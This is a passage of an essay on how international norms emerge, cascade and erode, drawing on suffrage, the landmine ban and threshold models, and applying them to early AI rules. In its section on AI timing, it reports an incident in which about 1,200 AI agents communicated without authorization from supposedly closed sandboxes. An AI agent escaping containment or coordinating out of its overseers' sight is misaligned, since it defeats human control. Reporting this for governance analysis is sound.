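# Norm entrepreneurs, norm cascades and early rules for AI

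## What an international norm is and how norms are said to spread

An international norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a given kind, most often states. Examples include the standards that soldiers should spare the enemy's medics, that women should have the vote, and that no emergency justifies torture. No world government enforces these standards, so scholars of international relations study where they come from, why governments follow them and why they break down. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how norms spread. It describes a life cycle in which campaigners persuade some states to adopt a new standard, others follow quickly once adoption passes a tipping point, and eventually people stop arguing about the standard.

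Scholars disagree about how long norms last. Some say that particular norms, such as those against torture and mercenaries, are dead or dying, while Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that norms nearly always survive in some altered form. The same question now applies to the rules that governments, AI companies and engineers are writing for artificial intelligence, including AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools with little supervision. These rules may last, or the people who wrote them may drop them once agents are numerous and competing and the rules have become burdensome to keep.

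### Defining and detecting a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink use a definition that most of the field accepts: a norm is a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" matters because a community judges conduct proper or improper, and its members respond with praise or stigma. In their encyclopedia entry *Norms*, Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026) use this social judgment to distinguish norms from personal preferences, habits and conventions. They also distinguish beliefs about what other people do from beliefs about what other people think one should do. People conform when they expect others both to comply and to approve of compliance, so a false impression that everyone else has stopped complying can weaken the enforcement of a norm that most people still hold.

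A norm needs the approval only of those who hold it, so calling something a norm doesn't imply that it is good. Slaveholders and many other people thought slavery was proper, and Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery could not have existed without that belief.

A norm is also narrower than everyday talk suggests. Sovereignty and slavery are each collections of norms, and the norms in each have changed over time. "AI safety" is also too broad to be a single norm, and a better candidate would be the rule that a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The political scientist Carla Winston, whose analysis Dal Mastio and Panizza summarize, breaks a norm of this size into a problem, a value that makes the problem matter, and a behaviour that counts as the right response. In the testing example, the problem is that a model might help someone build a weapon, the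 value is public safety, and the behaviour is the test. If two companies agreed on the problem and the value but chose different behaviours, Winston would place both behaviours in one "norm cluster".

Researchers cannot observe a shared judgement directly, so they look for evidence of it in what actors say, especially when they break the rule. In the late 1990s, while other governments were moving towards a ban on anti-personnel landmines, the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using them in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink read these explanations as evidence that Washington recognized the emerging norm, since without one it would have had nothing to explain. They therefore measure the existence of a norm separately from compliance with it. This also avoids circular reasoning, because a researcher who inferred the norm from behaviour could not then use the norm to explain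 that behaviour.

Using excuses as evidence of a norm has limits. An excuse shows that a government knows what its audience expects, but not that it shares the expectation. And when everyone has absorbed a norm, there are no excuses to find, because nobody considers breaking it.

Written rules are easier to find, but it is also easy to overrate them as evidence of a norm. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, warn that ratifying a treaty need not change what a government does, that resolutions may be mere compromises, and that some strong norms are backed by only weak law. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, similarly questions whether all human rights have become norms. According to Simmons and Jo, researchers have largely settled on combining evidence from the rules, the behaviour of states, and the social response to violations. The two also agree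 with Richard Price, a scholar of weapons prohibitions, that no fixed amount of state practice marks the point at which a norm is settled.

### The life cycle

The process starts with norm entrepreneurs, who are people, groups or states that try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who left the battle of Solferino in 1859 determined to protect the wounded and those who treat them. He helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention. Commanders at the time regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them otherwise. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this as typical, since a new norm always has to compete with older norms and with existing ideas about interests.

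Campaigners of this kind seldom gain materially, and Finnemore and Sikkink attribute their efforts to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. They add that many entrepreneurs act on a new understanding of their interests. Suffragists, for example, first had to persuade most women that the vote was in women's interest. Entrepreneurs also need an organization to work from. Some build one, while others use an existing body such as the World Bank, where the many economists on staff resisted anti-poverty norms whose costs and benefits they could not quantify.

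Once enough states have adopted the norm, rarely fewer than a third, it spreads faster. The adopters, international organizations and campaign networks press the remaining states with praise and criticism, sometimes backed by sanctions or incentives. Governments respond because they want legitimacy and a sense of belonging, and because their leaders want others to think well of them. Finnemore and Sikkink call this rapid spread a norm cascade, a term they took from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

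In the final stage, internalization, actors follow the norm without debate. Professions contribute much to this process. Medical training teaches doctors to value life above all else, while military training teaches soldiers to sacrifice it for strategic goals. As professionals take jobs in ministries and international organizations, they bring their assumptions into policy. Repetition also helps, because officials who work together for years on technical tasks can come to trust one another out of habit.

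| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs and the organizations they work through | Empathy, altruism, commitment to an idea | Persuasion |
| Norm cascade | States that have already adopted, international organizations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Socialization through praise, censure, sanctions and example |
| Internalization | Professions and bureaucracies | Little conscious motive, since the conduct seems obvious | Habit and professional training |

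Scholars who argue over whether states obey norms from choice or from habit may therefore be looking at different stages.

Women's suffrage is the main example. Finnemore and Sikkink date the emergence of the norm from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, a women's rights meeting in the United States, and an international campaign followed in 1904. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. A quantitative study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, on which Finnemore and Sikkink rely, found that before 1930 no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. After 1930 countries adopted it without such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted it before great powers such as the United States and Britain, which followed ten to twenty years later.

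The contrast between eighty years and twenty slightly overstates the support for the model. New Zealand, the first adopter, did not act until 1893, so the first twenty adoptions took under four decades, or about one every two years. The later rate was still more than four times as high. Twenty states were about a third of the world's total in 1930, so the forty-eight probably include some newly independent countries that wrote their constitutions when votes for women were already common. Including women's suffrage in a new constitution is also a kind of imitation, but it is easier than overturning an established male franchise.

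Many norms never reach a tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink did not think that completing the cycle was inevitable. Many of the people who fought for suffrage and against slavery also organized a powerful international campaign for temperance, which failed. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms about equality and about protecting vulnerable people from bodily harm spread more easily across cultures than others do. That explanation fits these cases, but the outcomes were known before anyone offered it.

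Dal Mastio and Panizza describe how later scholars have moved further away from linear cascade models and towards studying norms that coexist, compete and sometimes die. They also report work by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss showing that norms can arise from the development, testing and deployment of autonomous weapons, without public debate, a legal text or any need for persuasion. What engineers and soldiers regularly do comes to define what is appropriate, even where it conflicts with more basic commitments.

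### Measuring how well a norm stands

The life cycle model ends with internalization and doesn't provide a way to measure how well a norm holds up under attack. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann proposed one in 2019. They consider a norm robust to the extent that actors accept it in what they say and let it guide what they do, and they use four measures to assess this. In *Breaking the Ban?*, Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) applied the framework to the prohibition of torture and specified what evidence would show weakening on each measure.

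- Concordance is belief in the legitimacy of the norm and of the institutions that monitor it. Treaty ratifications and official statements are the usual evidence. Weakening would appear as withdrawals, or as wider acceptance of exceptions.
- Third-party reactions are what others do when somebody violates or disputes the norm. Criticism and sanctions support it, and silence or applause undermines it.
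- Compliance is the match between the norm and actual conduct.
- Implementation is the adoption of the norm into law and institutions. Schmidt and Sikkink include enforcement here, meaning that violators face some prospect of punishment. Governments that repeal the relevant laws or dismantle the relevant bodies weaken it.

The measures can give conflicting results. By 2000 more than 120 countries had ratified the United Nations convention against torture, yet many states still tortured people and few institutions existed to stop them. Whether the norm looked like a success therefore depended on whether a researcher counted ratifications or examined what happened in prisons.

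Scholars disagree most about compliance. Percy and Sandholtz deny that it is the right test of a norm's strength, because norms can survive even high levels of violation. They prefer the term resilience, meaning a norm's capacity to recover or remain viable after a challenge, and they attribute it to the wider network of norms to which each norm belongs. They reject the diagnoses of norm death made by Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, who see the danger in violations that go unpunished. On either view, the number of violations alone is poor evidence of a norm's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that assessments of robustness vary widely and have often led to competing conclusions, and differences like these help explain why.

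The effect of a challenge also depends on its content. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) distinguishes disputes over whether a norm applies to a particular situation from disputes over whether it should govern situations of that type at all. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) found that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims and tend to stay robust when the argument is about application, provided the argument does not become permanent. The distinction is hard to use in practice, because a government that wants to get rid of a norm has good reason to present its case as a dispute over application.

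### What "early" means for AI, and whose rules count

It is too late to write rules before AI agents exist or work in large groups. In July 2026, during an incident involving OpenAI, about 1,200 agents communicated with each other without authorization from separate sandboxes, test environments that are supposed to be closed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported this after an inquiry by two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research. Rules can still be "early" if they are written before agents acting for rival owners routinely deal with each other, because an owner would then gain an advantage if its agent dropped a rule. Even that may be late for some purposes. If the finding about autonomous weapons also applies to AI agents, the daily practice of building and deploying them is setting standards while diplomats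 are still drafting rules.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) took up Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of norm entrepreneurship, proposing it as a subject for research in AI governance and leaving the study of socialization until governance structures had solidified further. The relevant actors are harder to list for AI than they were for suffrage, where Finnemore and Sikkink counted states. Companies write many of the rules that bear on AI, and a company can promote a rule, be bound by it and compete with everyone else it binds. Engineers can also build a rule into the system itself. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes designers who prescribe norms to agents in advance, let norms emerge from the agents' interactions, or supply a starting set and allow it to adapt.

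AI agents might conceivably hold norms of their own. Computer scientists who study groups of artificial agents usually say that a norm has emerged when a fixed share of the population, from 35 to 100 per cent depending on the study, has adopted a behaviour. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that this definition fails for large language models because it assumes that the experimenter designed the mechanism by which agents learn or punish. With language models, the experimenter may not know what that mechanism is. The definition also omits the idea that agents ought to behave in a certain way, so what it counts as a norm may be only a shared habit.

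Compliance with an early AI rule is weak evidence that the rule has stuck if the rule is easy to follow. A company that has promised to test its models before release has a stronger reason to break that promise when a rival is about to release first. The rule has stuck if the company still tests, other companies and governments still object to those that do not, and the staff and procedures for testing remain in place. It has changed if its adherents narrow its scope or replace it with another rule while still accepting that the problem calls for one, which Percy and Sandholtz call modification and replacement. It has been overturned if companies openly deny the duty to test, violations draw no criticism, and the testing teams are gone. Cases between change and overthrow are harder to classify, because repeated exceptions can eventually leave a rule with little effect even though everyone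 still professes it.

Simmons and Jo compare a norm's supporters to the holdings in an investment portfolio. If the supporters have different interests, a shock that makes the norm burdensome for some will leave others still supporting it, but if the shock affects them all alike, support may collapse at once. AI companies that compete for the same customers look like a poorly diversified portfolio. Governments, insurers and professional bodies face different burdens, so their support might sustain a rule that the companies alone would abandon.

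Evidence on this is available because several AI companies publish their safety frameworks (policies that link a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards) and any revisions to them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), a mainly conceptual paper about how organizations come to accept departures from their own standards, proposes coding the direction of successive revisions and comparing it with competitive events and safety incidents. Such a study would show what companies declare and some of what they implement. Compliance is harder to observe from outside, so the paper suggests adding testimony from company staff to the same timeline.

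## How campaigners create a norm: the landmine ban, 1991 to 1997

An anti-personnel landmine is a small explosive that goes off when a person steps on or touches it. In 1991 most armies regarded such mines as ordinary equipment. Six years later more than 120 governments signed a treaty in Ottawa agreeing to stop using, making, stockpiling and trading them. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) studies the campaign behind the treaty as a hard test of whether private groups can create international norms. Earlier research had mostly studied such groups in fields other than security, whereas the landmine campaigners had to change what governments thought they needed for their defence.

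### Naming and framing the problem

Price found that for most of their history, mines were weapons "of no particular ill repute". Critics called them barbarous and cowardly when they first appeared in nineteenth-century wars, but armies gradually accepted them as an efficient way to protect borders and bases. In 1980 governments agreed to weak restrictions in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Officials negotiated the protocol with almost no outside scrutiny.

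In 1991 Physicians for Human Rights, Asia Watch and a women's commission that worked with refugees began to call for a ban on landmines. All three were fairly small organizations with experience in war zones. Physicians for Human Rights and Asia Watch, along with the International Committee of the Red Cross, published data from field hospitals that showed how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries. Until then nobody had known the scale of the problem. Surgeons in Cambodia and Afghanistan had seen a steady number of amputations in their own areas, and the reports presented these as one problem with one cause.

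Campaigners also had to change how people talked about mines. Finnemore and Sikkink call this framing, which means using language that names, interprets and dramatizes an issue. Military writing treated mines as a technical matter of defence. The campaign put the victims first, using photographs to show the people behind the statistics and tell their stories. It also publicized the cost of clearing mines, the unusable farmland, and the burden on families supporting survivors. The end of the Cold War helped, because governments were starting to discuss the security of individuals as well as states.

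The campaigners' frame simplified the facts by presenting civilians as the most likely victims, even though some data contradicted this. Besides appealing to sympathy, campaigners cited studies which found that mines had little offensive value and hardly affected the outcome of wars. A defence ministry that accepted these findings could give up mines without thinking it was losing much.

### Attaching the ban to accepted rules

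Price uses "grafting" to mean attaching a new rule to one that people already accept. The laws of war already required fighters to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, but a mine explodes under either. Campaigners also compared mines to chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, arguing that both threaten large numbers of people, kill indiscriminately and tend to escape their users' control.

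The comparison was loose, since a single mine usually injures one person or a few, but it supported the case for a ban. The 1980 protocol only required armies to use mines more carefully, which left each commander to weigh the military benefit against the danger to civilians. Governments had already accepted that some weapons were unacceptable whatever their military benefit, and the campaign asked them to treat mines the same way.

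Price also describes how campaigners reversed the burden of proof. Critics of a weapon normally have to show why armies should give it up. The campaigners kept asking governments to show why they needed mines, and many officials had no good answer ready.

### Organizations and the first governments

In 1992 Human Rights Watch and several other groups launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which grew to include more than a thousand organizations. Human Rights Watch brought money, professional staff and access to decision-makers. The Red Cross took part in a public advocacy campaign for the first time in its history, while continuing the discreet diplomacy for which governments trusted it. This division of labour let the campaign embarrass a government in public while the Red Cross kept talking to it in private.

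Finnemore and Sikkink observe that such networks can rarely coerce powerful states and have to persuade them. Among the first governments the landmine campaign persuaded, the United States stopped exporting mines and Belgium became the first country to ban them. Each national measure made support for a ban look more normal and put pressure on governments that had done nothing. When treaty negotiations opened, the campaign published lists of governments that supported a ban and those that objected.

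Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that praise mattered more than shame at this stage. In her account, the early supporters wanted to be seen as leaders, whereas the life cycle model would suggest that they were imitating their peers. She also argues that opposition from the United States, Russia and China helped the ban to take off. This explanation fits a country like Canada, which could hardly have led on an issue that a great power had already claimed. It is difficult to test, though, because ministers would give much the same speech whether they wanted prestige or believed in the cause.

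Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose is compromised without that state's support. They give France and Britain as examples, because both produced mines and came to support the treaty in mid-1997. They also count as critical South Africa under Nelson Mandela, whose moral standing influenced other governments, especially in Africa.

### Leaving the consensus forum

At France's request, a conference to review the conventional weapons treaty met in 1995 and 1996. It decided by consensus, so any member could block a ban. Outside organizations could attend the main conference only as members of a government's delegation. The conference tightened the rules, distinguishing "smart" mines that disable themselves from "dumb" ones that do not, but it did not ban anti-personnel mines.

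In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a meeting in Ottawa by inviting governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. The negotiations that followed took fourteen months. Under their different rules, only governments that had declared their support for a ban could vote, and two-thirds of them could decide if consensus failed. Other governments and the campaign organizations could only observe, although the campaign organizations did much to lead the process. China, India and Russia did not take part. The United States took part and tried to weaken the text, but it no longer had a veto.

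The Canadian approach depended on earlier work by others, since the governments that joined the talks already broadly agreed on a ban by the time the talks left the United Nations forum. Its drawback was that several of the largest military powers, whose mines mattered most to the treaty's purpose, stayed out. The campaign would have had a weaker rule, and perhaps no ban, if the treaty had included them.

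### The text and the signatures

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a precise text makes a norm easier to enforce because it settles what counts as a violation and lets governments coordinate their disapproval. The landmine rules agreed in 1996, for example, covered mines "primarily designed" for a person to set off, and campaigners feared that armies would evade the rules by claiming that a mine had some other primary purpose. The Ottawa treaty omitted "primarily". It also gave each party four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear its mined land. It allowed no reservations but let parties withdraw, as several European states bordering Russia have since done.

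States signed the treaty in December 1997, although Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 of them "ratified" it. Price counts 122 signatories. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign, put the number at 121 in remarks that appear in Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, and added that three countries ratified at the same time. A government that signs a treaty announces that it intends to join and must not undermine the treaty in the meantime. Ratification, which often needs a vote in parliament, makes the treaty binding. The landmine treaty required forty ratifications and did not come into force until March 1999.

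The mistake matters because the December signatures show that public support for the norm spread very fast, but not how fast governments accepted a legal duty, changed their laws or destroyed their mines.

### Why most proposed norms never start

The landmine campaign makes these techniques look more reliable than they are, because people studying how norms begin tend to choose successful campaigns. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, points out that for every weapon campaigners have had banned since the early 1990s, at least one comparable weapon has faced no serious campaign. On the blog Duck of Minerva, she lists depleted uranium, fuel-air explosives and weapons designed to cause pain as examples that receive less attention.

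Carpenter's explanation is that the rest of an advocacy network tends to follow the choices of a few well-connected organizations, called gatekeepers. In disarmament these are chiefly Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross. A norm entrepreneur with a good case but no gatekeeper's support will seldom reach the governments that matter. Gatekeepers don't choose issues by the severity of the harm alone. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why campaigners took up autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist as a category, before depleted uranium, which reportedly damages the health of thousands of people in conflict zones.

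To find out how the choice happens, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, held focus groups with people who work in the field. Participants mentioned the qualities of the entrepreneur and the adopting organization, as well as the wider political context. But when they judged specific candidate issues, they most consistently talked about the nature of the issue and relations between organizations in the network. These answers are good evidence of how professionals explain their decisions, but may be weaker evidence of what drives those decisions. A rival explanation gives more weight to individual staff, who move between organizations and promote issues that suit their expertise and careers.

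Autonomous weapons later provided something close to a test of the gatekeeper theory. In 2011 Carpenter used them as an example of a neglected issue. Researchers had been warning about them for years and had formed a committee on robot arms control in 2009, but governments took little notice. Human Rights Watch adopted the issue in 2012, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and United Nations bodies started to discuss it the same year. The sequence fits the theory well, although the public argument about armed drones probably helped too.

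Proposals that get past the gatekeepers still meet opponents. In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield (2015) calls actors "antipreneurs" if they defend an entrenched norm against people who want to replace it. He thinks scholars have neglected them, and that this has biased the field towards cases in which norms changed. An entrepreneur has to show both that the present rule causes a moral problem and that a workable alternative exists, so an antipreneur can win by defeating either claim. Most people also prefer the status quo unless it fails catastrophically, and a new rule is easier to criticize because nobody has tried it.

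Institutions add to this advantage because consensus rules and vetoes let a few states stop a change. States can also cut budgets or move a discussion to a friendlier committee. From 2007 the United Nations Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, sought a new adviser and some extra staff to promote the responsibility to protect, the principle that states must shield people from mass atrocities. Opponents in the budget committee held up these minor changes until 2010.

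Reformers gain the same advantage once they win. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits only with three-quarters of the vote. Between 1979 and 1982 opponents of whaling raised its membership from 17 to 39 by recruiting sympathetic states, and then set the commercial quota at zero. Japan, which had been defending the old rule, now had to overturn the new one. By 2015 the commission's 89 members were about evenly split. Bloomfield estimates that Japan's side needed about 45 new members, but if everyone voted it would have needed nearer 89, since each recruit also enlarges the total. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A demanding voting rule can therefore protect a norm's text for decades, but it can't stop a dissatisfied state from leaving.

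Opponents can use framing too. Bloomfield cites research by Andrew Payne on activists who wanted global labour standards for workers in poor countries. Governments of those countries answered that the North was imposing its will on the South and disguising protectionism as concern, and the activists largely failed. Their technique was not obviously worse than the landmine campaigners'. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, concludes that success in security campaigns depends on resources and partnerships, which campaigners can build, and on uncertainty about policy and how readily an issue can be reframed, which they mostly can't control.

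### What transfers to AI

In 2020, the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers. They use the term "autonomous weapon" for one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so their criticism of the autonomous weapons campaign comes partly from within the movement.

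| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons (to 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| Accepted rule to build on | No unnecessary suffering | Distinguish soldiers from civilians | Human control, not yet a binding rule |
| What the rule covers | A recognizable weapon | A recognizable weapon | A function that almost any weapon could have |
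| Leading governments | Sweden, France | Canada | None of comparable influence |
| Forum | United Nations weapons convention | Separate talks after the convention failed to agree a ban | United Nations weapons convention |
| Result | Ban in 1995 | Ban in 1997 | No treaty |

Rosert and Sauer found that the landmine campaign's methods of building coalitions and supplying expertise had transferred well to the campaign against autonomous weapons, but that its framing had transferred badly. By May 2020 the newer campaign had 160 member organizations in 66 countries, and tens of thousands of experts and public figures had signed open letters supporting it. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but made the subject sound like science fiction, which helped governments that called the talks premature. The argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers had worked against mines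 because a mine will never improve. It is weaker against autonomous weapons because their software might improve, and they could one day make fewer such mistakes than a remote operator.

They therefore advised campaigners to argue that letting a machine make life-and-death decisions violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also preferred to require meaningful human control rather than ban a category of weapon that nobody could define. Both suggestions are sensible, but each has a drawback. A government that cares mainly about the number of civilian deaths may reject the dignity argument, and the word "meaningful" could lead to the kind of dispute that the landmine negotiators avoided by deleting "primarily".

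Rosert and Sauer's advice on the forum is less convincing. They thought 30 supporting states were too few to leave the weapons convention, and suggested pressing it to adopt majority voting instead. States that benefit from consensus would have strong reasons to resist that change. The number of supporters may also matter less than Rosert and Sauer imply. Only 25 states backed a declaration on cluster munitions in 2006, and Norway still led a separate process to a treaty two years later, although they note that the 25 included several influential European governments. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the convention after one failed review conference, while those against autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles over ten years, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

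Civilian AI systems resemble autonomous weapons more than mines because they have many uses, cause no characteristic injury, and can be given more or less freedom to act by their developers. A duty, such as testing a model before release or keeping a person able to stop it, is easier to state than a ban on a type of system. The landmine campaign could tell generals that they would lose little by giving up mines, but an AI company that accepts a limit on its main product may lose customers to a rival.

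Some AI policies have spread without anything like the landmine campaign. *The Missing Norm Champions*, a paper for a June 2026 conference of the British International Studies Association, reports that more than 60 countries have published national AI policies since 2016, over two dozen of them in the developing world. It finds no push from international organizations behind their spread. This challenges the assumption that a policy needs a champion abroad, though it does not rule out the influence of companies, consultants or the example of neighbouring governments.

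The spread of national AI policies is weaker evidence about restraints on AI. A national AI policy usually promises investment, skills and a new agency, which most governments want anyway, so nobody has to persuade them to give anything up. Policies that spread in this way may also lack defenders later. The landmine campaign continued after it won the ban, and has published regular reports on governments' compliance since 1999. No one may be monitoring a government that quietly drops an AI policy it copied from a neighbour.

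## Tipping points and why states join after them

In the life cycle model, campaigners persuade the first governments to adopt a norm, but most governments join later because enough others already have. Sociologists studied this kind of decision in riots and strikes long before anyone applied the idea to treaties. Their arithmetic explains how a norm can spread quickly and how it can lose support.

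### Thresholds, forwards and backwards

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining seem to outweigh the drawbacks. Police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large crowd, so cautious people have high thresholds.

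Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends with one participant. A newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Similarly, the number of states that adopt a norm may be a poor guide to how much each of them wants it.

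In general, let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. If 60 per cent have joined so far, the participants in the next period will be everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less, so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, meaning that the share of people whose thresholds have been met equals the share already rioting. The outcome can be very sensitive to the spread of thresholds. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, then gradually widened the curve. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

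Luck also affects the outcome. Suppose a city's population has evenly spread thresholds, like the first crowd, and 100 people gather at random. Granovetter calculated a 37 per cent chance that the crowd has no instigator, and a further 14 per cent chance that it has one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. More than half of such crowds would therefore produce one rioter or none. Luck could likewise produce very different results for two proposed norms with equally good arguments and equally able campaigners.

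The simple model doesn't let anyone leave, but Granovetter noted that when some rioters move away, others may stop, and then others again. He called this a "reverse bandwagon". To apply the idea to a norm, suppose that 100 states, with thresholds from 0 to 99, have all adopted it, and that each stays only while the number of other members is at least equal to its threshold. The state with threshold 50 then leaves because the norm has become too burdensome. The state with threshold 99 now has only 98 other members, so it leaves, which leaves the state with threshold 98 with only 97, so it leaves too. The departures continue until 50 members remain, where the state with threshold 49 still has the 49 other members it needs.

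How many states leave depends on which one leaves first. If the most reluctant member leaves, nobody follows, but if the instigator leaves, everyone does. A small added burden on every member can shrink the group more than a large one on a single member. If every threshold rises by one, the state that now needs 100 other members has only 99, so it leaves, and the others follow until none are left.

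Evenly spaced thresholds exaggerate the danger, because they leave the most reluctant member with exactly as many companions as it needs. If no state needed more than 50 companions, the group could lose 49 members before anyone else followed. In this model, a norm is safer the further its current membership exceeds the thresholds of its least committed members, and a list of signatories doesn't show how large that margin is.

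A norm can also last because it is already widespread. In the altered crowd, where only one person rioted, full participation would have been stable if the crowd had somehow reached it, because nobody needed more than 99 others to take part. The same people can therefore settle at one participant or at 100, depending on where they start. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2020), which refines the model, also finds this dependence on the past, known as hysteresis. This gives some support to agreeing on rules early, since a norm could survive in conditions under which it would never have spread. But if such a norm collapsed, restoring the conditions that had sustained it might not bring its members back.

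### How many states, and which ones

Finnemore and Sikkink applied the idea of a tipping point to states and proposed two tentative hypotheses. One is that a norm rarely tips before a third of the world's states have adopted it. Women's suffrage tipped in 1930, when about a third of states had adopted it. By May 1997 some 60 states, also about a third, supported a ban on landmines, and roughly twice as many signed the treaty that December.

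Researchers found the fraction by looking back at two norms that succeeded. Testing it would require counting the norms that reached a third and then stalled. The two cases also measure different things, since the suffrage figure counts countries that had changed their own voting laws and the landmine figure counts governments that had announced their support. And "rarely before a third" describes a minimum, so a norm that stalls at 40 per cent doesn't contradict it. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and no criteria for predicting where or when one would. If states behave like Granovetter's crowds, a fixed fraction is unlikely to work, because the tipping point depends on how their thresholds are distributed, and nobody has measured those thresholds.

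Finnemore and Sikkink also suggested treating a treaty's entry into force as a rough sign that enough states accept a norm for it to exist. The landmine treaty entered into force more than a year after the rush of signatures, so this sign came too late to predict the rush.

The other hypothesis is that some states' adoption of a norm matters more than others'. Britain and France, whose support helped the landmine ban in 1997, had also been essential to the spread of the first Geneva Convention in Europe about 130 years earlier. But not every important state has to agree. The United States at first supported a landmine ban and later refused to sign the treaty, and the norm spread anyway.

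A threshold model can include influential states by giving them extra weight, as Granovetter did for friends. A person with a threshold of 50 per cent would not join if 48 people in a crowd of 100 had done so. But if that person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and each friend counts double, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. A small state might likewise give more weight to its allies and neighbours than to distant countries. The same weighting would make an influential state's departure more damaging.

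But Russia, China and the United States were also critical to the purpose of the landmine ban, and the cascade happened without them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, is a starker example, since more than a third of the world's states have joined it but no state with nuclear weapons has. A norm can evidently spread among states that have little to give up even when the states whose conduct it is meant to change do not join. Support from critical states may therefore better predict whether a norm will achieve anything than whether it will spread.

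### Tipping in the laboratory

Researchers have produced tipping points in small groups of people, though no one can run a controlled experiment on states. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. They saw only their partners' choices and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

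The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. These minorities made up between 15 and 35 per cent of their groups. In the five groups where the minority was below 25 per cent, on average only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was 25 per cent or more, most of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

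Earlier estimates of the critical share ranged from 10 per cent, in simulations of language, to 40 per cent, in studies of women in organizations. Centola and colleagues don't regard 25 per cent as universal. In their model, people choose the name that has worked best in recent encounters. The critical share rises with the number of encounters they remember, but stays well below half. Other researchers have since run the naming game with populations of language models.

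A name for a face has no moral content, and neither name was better than the other. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, a working paper that a journal published in 2021, studied something closer to a norm that has become a burden. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, randomly matched partners chose between blue and green. Blue paid more at first, so every group settled on it. The rewards then shifted to favour green for one participant at a time, until everyone would have been better off if the whole group had changed. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger for someone whose choice was unusual in the group, so it was expensive to change first.

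The researchers calculated the tipping threshold, meaning the share of people who must abandon blue before it pays the rest to follow, as

0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*,

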